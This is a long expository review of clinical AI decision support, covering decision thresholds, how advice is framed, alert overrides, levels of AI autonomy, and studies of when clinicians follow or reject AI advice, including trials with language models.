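Suppose a model accurately predicts who will develop an untreatable brain disease within ten years. It fails the first condition if the choice is which drug to prescribe, because no drug treats the disease. Baydili and colleagues call models "clinically inert" if they perform well in many settings but don't help anyone make a decision. But *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* also counts telling a patient about an untreatable disease, or referring the patient elsewhere, as decisions that require a certain probability of disease. A patient who learns of the risk might join a trial or retire earlier, so the same score can be actionable for the patient even if it isn't for the neurologist.

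An alert that repeats what a clinician already knows fails the fourth condition. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, describes clinicians who get a "high risk" flag for a patient they already know is deteriorating. They often still have to check the data behind the flag, acknowledge it and record whether they agree, which adds work without changing the patient's care. The same flag could still be useful to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient.

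### The treatment threshold

A clinician has to decide whether or not to do a biopsy using evidence that comes in degrees. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between the evidence and the decision. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975 to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. There are four possible results, each with a value, or utility: treating someone who has the condition (U₁), treating someone who doesn't (U₂), not treating someone who has it (U₃), and not treating someone who doesn't (U₄). As *The threshold model revisited* sets out, the expected values of the two choices are:

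treating: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

not treating: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Let B be the benefit of treating someone with the condition, which is U₁ − U₃, and H the harm of treating someone without it, which is U₄ − U₂. Treating is better when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The same formula works for a biopsy if H is the harm of doing one on a benign nodule and B is the benefit of doing one on a cancer. If the benefit is nine times the harm, then H = 1, B = 9 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The endocrinologist's estimate after the flag was 19%, which favours a biopsy. Among 100 such patients, biopsies would do 19 × 9 = 171 units of good and 81 units of harm. At the original 5%, they would do 45 units of good and 95 of harm.

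Surgery has a higher threshold, because it does much more harm to a healthy person than a needle does. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a later version of the model with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, investigates if it is between the two, and treats without further tests if it is above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the disease and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria and lung cancer. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

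An output can change a decision only if it moves the clinician's estimate across the threshold. The thyroid tool's flag raises the endocrinologist's estimate above the 10% threshold. A benign rating would only have lowered an estimate that was already too low for a biopsy. If the threshold were 25%, neither result would lead to a biopsy, so there would be no point in running the tool to decide whether to do one.

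### The values in a cut-off

The nine-to-one ratio was an assumption. Because most thyroid cancers grow slowly, the benefit of finding one might be only three times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. The threshold would then be 25%, and the endocrinologist could reasonably decide not to biopsy the nodule at 19%. More data could improve the estimates of how often a biopsy causes bleeding or a cancer spreads, but someone would still have to judge how bad a month of worry is compared with a later diagnosis.

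Anyone who sets a cut-off is weighing the benefit of acting against the harm, even unintentionally. If the probabilities are calibrated, acting at a cut-off c makes sense only if the benefit and harm are in the ratio (1 − c) : c. A cut-off of 2% implies that the benefit is 49 times the harm, and a cut-off of 50% implies that they are equal. For the thyroid tool, a 50% cut-off would imply that missing a cancer is no worse than doing one needless biopsy, though a developer might choose it because it looks neutral. Choosing a cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases means accepting that 40% will go unflagged in return for fewer false alerts. Patients who weigh the benefits and harms differently would want different cut-offs.

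A tool that reports only a probability leaves the clinician to choose the cut-off for acting on it. However, *Owning Decisions* argues that even descriptive information involves value judgments. For example, someone has to decide whether a model predicts death or disability, and a doctor who sees only the risk of death may give too little thought to a patient's greater fear of disability.

### Five forms of the same advice

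The thyroid tool could present its result in several ways, and each leaves the endocrinologist a different amount to decide:

| Form of output | Example | What the endocrinologist still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "19% chance of cancer" | Whether 19% is high enough to act, and what to do |
| Category | "Highly suspicious" | What to do, without knowing how probable cancer is |
| List of options | "Biopsy, or scan again in six months" | Which option to choose, and whether the list left out a better one |
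| Single recommendation | "Biopsy" | Whether to accept it |
| Order ready to sign | A completed biopsy request | Whether to sign it, and whether its details are right |

The forms further down the table save time but rely more on other people's judgements. A category depends on a cut-off, and a recommendation also depends on a view of which harms matter most. An endocrinologist who thinks a biopsy is worthwhile only above 25% can compare the tool's 19% estimate with that threshold, but can't tell from the word "Biopsy" whether the estimate was 19% or 90%.

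### Descriptive and prescriptive advice

Descriptive advice reports something about the patient, and prescriptive advice names an action. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether this difference affects how often people follow wrong advice. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

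Some participants received no AI advice. The rest received advice from either a fair model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Half of those who received advice saw a recommendation for police or medical help. The other half saw the call either flagged "for risk of violence" or not flagged.

Without advice, clinicians treated the groups alike. With the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With the biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant.

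Flags from the fair model also had less influence than its recommendations. A recommendation from that model to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. The biased model's recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.82, and its flag had no clear effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because there were too many of them. People without clinical training largely ignored flags from both models. Descriptive wording therefore protected people from bad advice partly by making all advice less influential. The choice between police and medical help isn't a typical medical decision.

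An experiment with harder medical decisions gave nearly the opposite result. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model that recommends how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure. Across the records of 6,928 patients, following the model seemed better than what the doctors had done, but not in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment without seeing the model's advice.

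The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice and withheld the advice in one case:

| Advice shown | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | n/a |

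Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No form of advice was significantly better than none, so the experiment doesn't show that this model helps in complex cases.

The single recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly the treatment it named, by about the same amount whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they were more likely to choose a neighbouring treatment, for example by following the advice on fluids but changing the drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues think a simple recommendation that physicians disagreed with made them reconsider the case, whereas the lists distracted them from the patient. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it is based on secondary analyses and a few comments.

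The two experiments' results may differ because they offered different choices. A physician choosing fluids and drugs can follow only part of the advice, but a person deciding between the police and medical help can't. Another possible reason is that the physicians were specialists in the condition. Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment, with 35 trauma clinicians and a simulated AI, adds a little support for recommendations. Clinicians made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but the study was small and found no significant difference between the two displays.

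The number of alternatives an output lists can also affect what clinicians choose. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US physicians two cases, including a patient with back pain who wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. An alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. When it named one such drug, 30.5% of physicians switched, and when it named two or more, 56.4% did. A third or fourth drug made no further difference. An influential older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir had found that a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep their original plan. Because Altinger and colleagues designed the cases so that every option was reasonable, their result doesn't show that a longer list improves choices.

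Citations may have a similar influence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model's help. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, compared with 34% otherwise. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, compared with 92% otherwise. The citations may not have caused all of these differences, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

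### Alert overrides and alert fatigue

Hospital clinicians have long rejected computer advice, mostly from software that warns about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Much of this software applies fixed rules and isn't AI. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

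People often blame alert fatigue when clinicians ignore alerts. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines it as a mental state that arises when alerts take up too much time and mental energy. It can lead clinicians to dismiss relevant and irrelevant alerts alike. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes. A clinician may have too much work to pick out the useful alerts, or may stop noticing an alert after seeing it many times. A hospital could address overload by reducing the clinician's other work, but to stop clinicians tuning out a repeated alert, it would have to show that alert less often.

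A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are fatigued. If 20% of a sepsis tool's flags are correct, a clinician who judged every flag perfectly would reject 80% of them. Suppose two hospitals each override 90 of 100 drug alerts:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that should change the order | 10 | 40 |
| of which overridden | 0 | 35 |
| Alerts that should not change the order | 90 | 60 |
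| of which overridden | 90 | 55 |

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged the alerts and the responses separately. Separate judgments are needed to distinguish a hospital with poor alerts and attentive doctors from one with better alerts whose doctors miss most of the important ones.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts the range was 63.4% to 100%, and for drug interaction alerts it was 0% to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. All five studies in Poly and colleagues'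 review that looked at harm from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Physicians sometimes override an alert but still intend to follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode about 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 33%, followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended", at 27.1%. So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they would do what the alert advised. Some may just have picked a convenient reason from the menu, but *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that physicians may override an alert and then order an electrocardiogram because of it. In its survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the system at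 least moderately useful.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that researchers have mostly inferred fatigue from overrides and response times. Using that fatigue to explain the overrides is circular. More accurate alerts may not reduce fatigue. Modi cites a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate.

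### From information to action

In all these experiments, nothing happened to a patient until a clinician decided on it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale of five levels for tools that may go further. The thyroid and prescribing examples here are illustrations of the levels:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Summarises the patient's earlier scans |
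| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a biopsy |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a biopsy order, which goes out when the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Renews certain prescriptions within set limits, without a doctor approving each one |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts a patient's blood pressure drugs for months and revises its own plan |

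A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. Epic's AI Charting would probably be at A2 when it queues an order, but not when it only writes a note. A tool's abilities don't determine its level either. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* observes that a highly capable system can have little authority if a clinician must approve each action in advance.

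Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, because the tool now prepares something that a computer system can carry out. An endocrinologist who writes a biopsy order has to enter the patient and the site, and while doing so might notice that the nodule is on the other side of the neck. A prepared order removes both that work and that check. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case, so approving 40 orders at once without reading them doesn't qualify. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, suggests letting an AI agent prepare low-risk work for review, with links to its sources, and deliberately slowing the clinician down before high-risk steps.

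The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the tool can act without a clinician authorising that particular case at the time. If a busy clinician does nothing, the order waits at A2 but goes through at A3. To override the tool at A3, the clinician has to stop or undo an action it has already started. Someone also has to weigh benefit against harm and set the threshold for action in advance, for every patient the tool will treat. The draft Utah law that Nonalgorithmic describes also separates tools that wait for a clinician's decision from those that act first.

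There is no agreement on which tasks should cross this boundary. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let AI agents do low-risk work automatically, such as watching laboratory results and spotting missing tests. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* would keep physicians in charge of high-stakes judgements where an output is hard to check, mistakes may be irreversible or time is critical. Time-critical judgements are the most debatable, because waiting for a physician does the most harm when minutes matter, but urgent action also leaves the least time to catch a mistake. Few of the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted AI to cross the boundary, even for low-risk refills.

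Liu and Liu don't treat higher levels as better, and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They want hospitals to record what each tool may do and under what conditions, and to withhold or suspend its actions when those conditions aren't met. They also want independent tests of whether different people assign a tool the same level. People might disagree about a sepsis score, for example, because it looks like A0 if it is only a number in the record, but more like A1 if the hospital tells staff to call a doctor whenever it passes 60.

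## When clinicians follow AI and when they override it

Appropriate reliance means following an AI tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias, and sometimes reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion.

### The override arithmetic

Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases. A clinician reviews every output, overrules ten of the right ones and replaces six of the 15 wrong ones with the correct answer:

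| | Clinician ends up right | Clinician ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (85 cases) | 75 | 10 |
| Tool wrong (15 cases) | 6 | 9 |

The clinician gets 81 cases right, four fewer than by accepting every AI output. Overriding raises accuracy only if a clinician corrects more errors than they introduce.

More generally, let a be the share of outputs that are right, s the share of right outputs that the clinician spoils, and c the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. Then:

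accuracy with overrides = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Accepting every output gives an accuracy of a, so overriding does better when

(1 − a) × c > a × s

In the example, the clinician overturned 40% of the tool's wrong outputs (c) and about 12% of its right ones (s), which takes some skill. But for overrides to improve accuracy when the tool is right 85% of the time, c has to be more than about 5.7 times s (85 ÷ 15), and here it is only a little over three times s. The threshold rises to 19 times for a tool that is right 95% of the time and falls to 1.5 times for one that is right 60% of the time. At the same override rates, the clinician would therefore improve on the 60% tool's accuracy but reduce the accuracy of the other two.

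This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the six corrected errors were missed cancers and the ten introduced errors led only to unnecessary biopsies, the clinician's overrides probably did more good than harm. A clinician whose overrides make the tool's results worse can also still benefit from using it. Someone who would get 70 cases right alone gets 11 more right with the tool. Rejecting a wrong output helps only if the clinician then finds the right answer, which is harder with 30 possible diagnoses than with two.

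### A count from Barrett's oesophagus

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, provide the figures for a real version of this calculation. They showed 22 endoscopists 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged whether each video showed cancer or its precursors, once with an AI tool and once without. The published counts cover 1,034 decisions:

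| Endoscopist without AI | AI tool | Decisions | Endoscopist right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,034 | 770 |

The endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions without AI and 74% with it. The tool was right in 85%. With AI, the endoscopists were wrong in 165 decisions where the tool was right. These make up 16% of all decisions, and Roser and colleagues describe them as cases where the endoscopists disregarded correct guidance. The endoscopists were right in 55 decisions where the tool was wrong. Accepting every output would have produced 110 more right decisions, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, but that leaves out the 55 decisions that would have become wrong.

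In almost all of the 165 decisions, the endoscopist had started with the wrong answer and kept it. In only 11 decisions, the endoscopist abandoned a right answer that matched the tool's. According to the paper's abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses changed to incorrect ones, but the 9% is these 11 as a share of the 122 decisions that changed. Of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, 31 (about 4%) became wrong.

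The middle rows of the table are the most informative because they cover cases where the endoscopist and the tool disagreed and one of them was right. Endoscopists switched to the tool's answer 36% of the time when it was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. They were cautious about changing their minds, but whether the advice was good made little difference. In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the tool, except that it "did not feel right".

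More than half of the videos showed cancer or its precursors, a far higher share than an endoscopist would see in routine checks. In a clinic, false alarms would therefore probably make up more of the tool's errors, and endoscopists might be better or worse at spotting those.

### Telling good advice from bad

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. In ten of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitudes to AI, such as trust, predicted how readily they accepted its advice. Wrong advice lowered their performance in nine of ten studies, often substantially. Clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, but many could not reliably tell which was which.

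If trust makes clinicians accept more of a tool's advice, whether right or wrong, then increasing trust helps only when the tool is usually better than they are. Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop treating higher trust as a success in itself. They also want studies to record what clinicians think of a tool, what they do with its advice and how well they perform. Only five of the 45 studies measured all three. Twelve studies used a simulated tool whose advice the researchers controlled, and only two took place in real care.

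*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulated AI tool. The tool was right about the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. They would surely have rated more than a fifth of the mammograms correctly with no suggestion, so the wrong suggestions must have misled many of them. But radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong about 30% of mammograms.

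In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, endoscopists classified lesions and then reconsidered their classifications with AI advice. They followed right advice more strongly than wrong advice, though wrong advice still made some of their judgments worse. They classified seven lesions correctly with the tool for every five they had classified correctly alone.

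A British trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* also found little sign of automation bias. CAMO-Net, the research network that ran the trial, describes it in *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*. With and without an AI tool, 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals decided whether patients in written cases should switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. They recognised and ignored wrong recommendations, and in most cases the tool made little difference to their decisions. However, they were significantly more likely to follow its advice when it recommended staying on intravenous antibiotics.

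The results challenge worries about overreliance, as CAMO-Net says, but only partly. Clinicians who mostly decide as they would have done anyway will ignore advice whether it is right or wrong. To show appropriate reliance, the trial would need to find that clinicians who were wrong at first changed their minds when the tool was right. "Do not switch" advice had more influence, which also suggests that people accept advice more easily when it fits their existing caution. In interviews for the same trial, clinicians described a cautious prescribing culture. A tool that always advised caution might keep patients on drips for longer without anyone noticing an error.

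### When the answer is a number

Many clinical judgements are estimates, so a clinician can move part of the way towards a tool's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

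AI improved the pathologists' estimates overall. In about 7% of cases, though, a pathologist replaced a correct first estimate with an inaccurate one from the AI. Earlier research in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because a pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different number even without AI. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often that happens.

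Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information because one saw it early. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They interpret this as anchoring.

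That interpretation is debatable. If two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, it's best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3. An expert who moves halfway towards a good tool's estimate is using the tool sensibly, but moving just as far when the tool is badly wrong is a problem. An average weight can't distinguish these cases, so the 7% is better evidence of a problem than the measure of anchoring.

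### Learning that a tool is wrong

A clinician who can't judge a single output might still learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

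The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

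On average, the physicians were about right for the patients the AI had expected to respond poorly, and too optimistic about the others. Their own decisions may explain this. The average physician left about 13 patients untreated in the low-sensitivity group but only about three in the other. With only three untreated patients, a physician would find it very hard to learn how many would have recovered anyway. By following the AI's label, the physicians missed the evidence that could have shown it was wrong, just as biopsying only the nodules that a thyroid tool flags would hide the cancers it misses.

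Following the label at first was reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. In one respect the experiment was easier than practice, where doctors rarely learn the outcome within seconds and some never do. But doctors in practice know a lot about their patients and drugs, and might question a label that made no medical sense. In a second experiment, the drug helped no one, and the physicians failed to realise it.

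Trust didn't explain the results. Physicians who liked AI, or thought this system reliable, did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did. This is an exception to the pattern Jackson and colleagues found, perhaps because even sceptical physicians had only the label to guide them when the first patients appeared.

### Language models as advisers

Clinicians can ask a language model to justify its answer and respond to objections, which might make its advice easier to use well. The first large disappointment came from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, as summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, although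 the model on its own scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* to test whether a different way of working would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both lists. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The model alone scored 87% in the main analysis, not significantly more than the doctors who used it.

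The 75% came from doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis, so their answers before and after can be compared. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is a good result overall, but an average hides the 12 cases that got worse. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. This is plausible, since the cases and unaided scores were nearly the same in both trials, but no one randomly assigned doctors to the old design or the new one.

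In the Pakistani trial by Qazi and colleagues, one group of doctors saw ChatGPT's advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and another saw only sound advice. The first group listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second. The first group's overall diagnostic reasoning score across all six cases was 14 points lower after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both saw sound advice, the difference on the three with planted errors was about 28 points.

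Not all of that is automation bias, because a doctor who noticed an error and ignored the advice still had to solve the case without help, whereas the comparison group had good advice on every case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the errors made doctors worse than they would have been alone. Half of the advice was wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would probably tolerate. The result does show that these doctors, who were free to ignore ChatGPT, didn't make up for its errors with their own reasoning.

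In a larger study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians in China. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians' plans scored 53.4 without help and 66.3 with an AI tool. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. The score counts how many of an expert panel's requirements a written plan meets, so physicians lost marks for precautions they knew about but didn't write down. The gap may therefore overstate how much good advice the physicians rejected.

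### What happened to patients

These experiments used videos, images and written cases, so they couldn't measure patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did. It took place in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. During the visit, the tool read the officer's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

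The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

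Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the officers left much of the tool's most urgent advice unused. A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' responses clinically unjustified.

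These totals imply that at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice, and that in at least 439 of those the officer did not fully follow it. In these clinics, rejecting good advice was a much more common problem than accepting bad advice. This is the reverse of what experiments with planted errors might suggest, largely because the tool was seldom wrong. However, the panel worked from records, and an officer may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

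An earlier evaluation in the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found that officers also seemed to adopt some harmful advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had asked an earlier version of the tool for advice. In 62% of visits, the officer changed nothing as a result. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) the officer seemed to have adopted the advice at least partly. No patient came to harm from it. Officers may have accepted harmful advice more readily than other advice, but the 62% and 58% figures aren't strictly comparable, because a harmful recommendation that matched the officer's existing plan could look as if the officer had adopted it.

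There is little other evidence on patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 studies of tools in use, five of which reported results for patients. Jackson and colleagues also mention two trials in real care, one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Clinicians in those trials rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

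### Expertise, time pressure and who goes first

Experts tend to trust AI less than other clinicians do. Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that experts followed advice less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two reported that experts were better at resisting wrong advice. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts improved more, and two found that experts improved more.

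An expert's reluctance to follow AI is useful if the expert is better than the tool and harmful if not, which partly explains these mixed results. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which experienced endoscopists identified the type of bowel polyp correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for an AI system. Deferring to that system would have made them less accurate. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the tool was far better than the four experts. The experts were right in 71% of decisions without the tool and 74% with it, while the other 18 endoscopists improved from 68% to 75%. The experts remained more confident than the others throughout, but were no more accurate when both groups used the tool. Four experts are too few to support a general claim.

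As a group, the clinicians with the least to gain from AI also trust it least, which Jackson and colleagues see as a hopeful sign. The pattern does not hold for individuals. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, the group with the most to gain. After using AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate, and both sets of students rated its influence on them higher than the remaining students did. They knew that AI had changed their minds but seemingly not whether it had made them more accurate.

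Clinicians rely more on AI when they are short of time, which is reasonable if the tool is good but leaves them less time to notice its errors. The pathology experts gave the AI estimates more weight when they had to hurry. They did not accept bad advice more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. AI also made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. Similarly, in a study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, time limits made unaided clinicians less accurate, but those with AI relied on it and did as well as clinicians without a time limit.

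Experiments give mixed support to the common assumption that clinicians should form their own view before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, and doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One study in the review also found better performance when the advice came first. But in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians given written explanations deferred more to the AI if they saw its output first. Seeing the output early may therefore help when the AI is right but make clinicians more likely to accept its errors.

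Another drawback of going first is that a diagnosis the clinician types into a chatbot can influence the chatbot's answer. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, but it seems to have been influenced by what the doctors wrote. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor who takes this agreement as a second opinion may just be seeing their own diagnoses repeated. A system could prevent this by having the model produce its list before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

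Forming a view first still has one clear advantage because it leaves a record of the clinician's judgement without AI. The Barrett's oesophagus study could separate good changes of mind from bad ones only because the endoscopists had also given an answer without AI. A hospital that stores only final decisions can count how often clinicians agree with a tool, but not how often the tool changed their minds.

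### Loss of skill

To correct a tool's errors, clinicians must be able to do at least part of its job without it. If regular use erodes that ability, c in the override arithmetic will fall. In the opening example, a clinician who corrects three errors instead of six, and still spoils ten right outputs, gets 78 cases right instead of 81. Deferring more often would improve this clinician's results but leave even less practice.

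The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* cites a multicentre study of endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely to find precancerous adenomas. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they later performed without it. The rate fell by about a fifth even though the later patients and procedures would normally have favoured a higher one.

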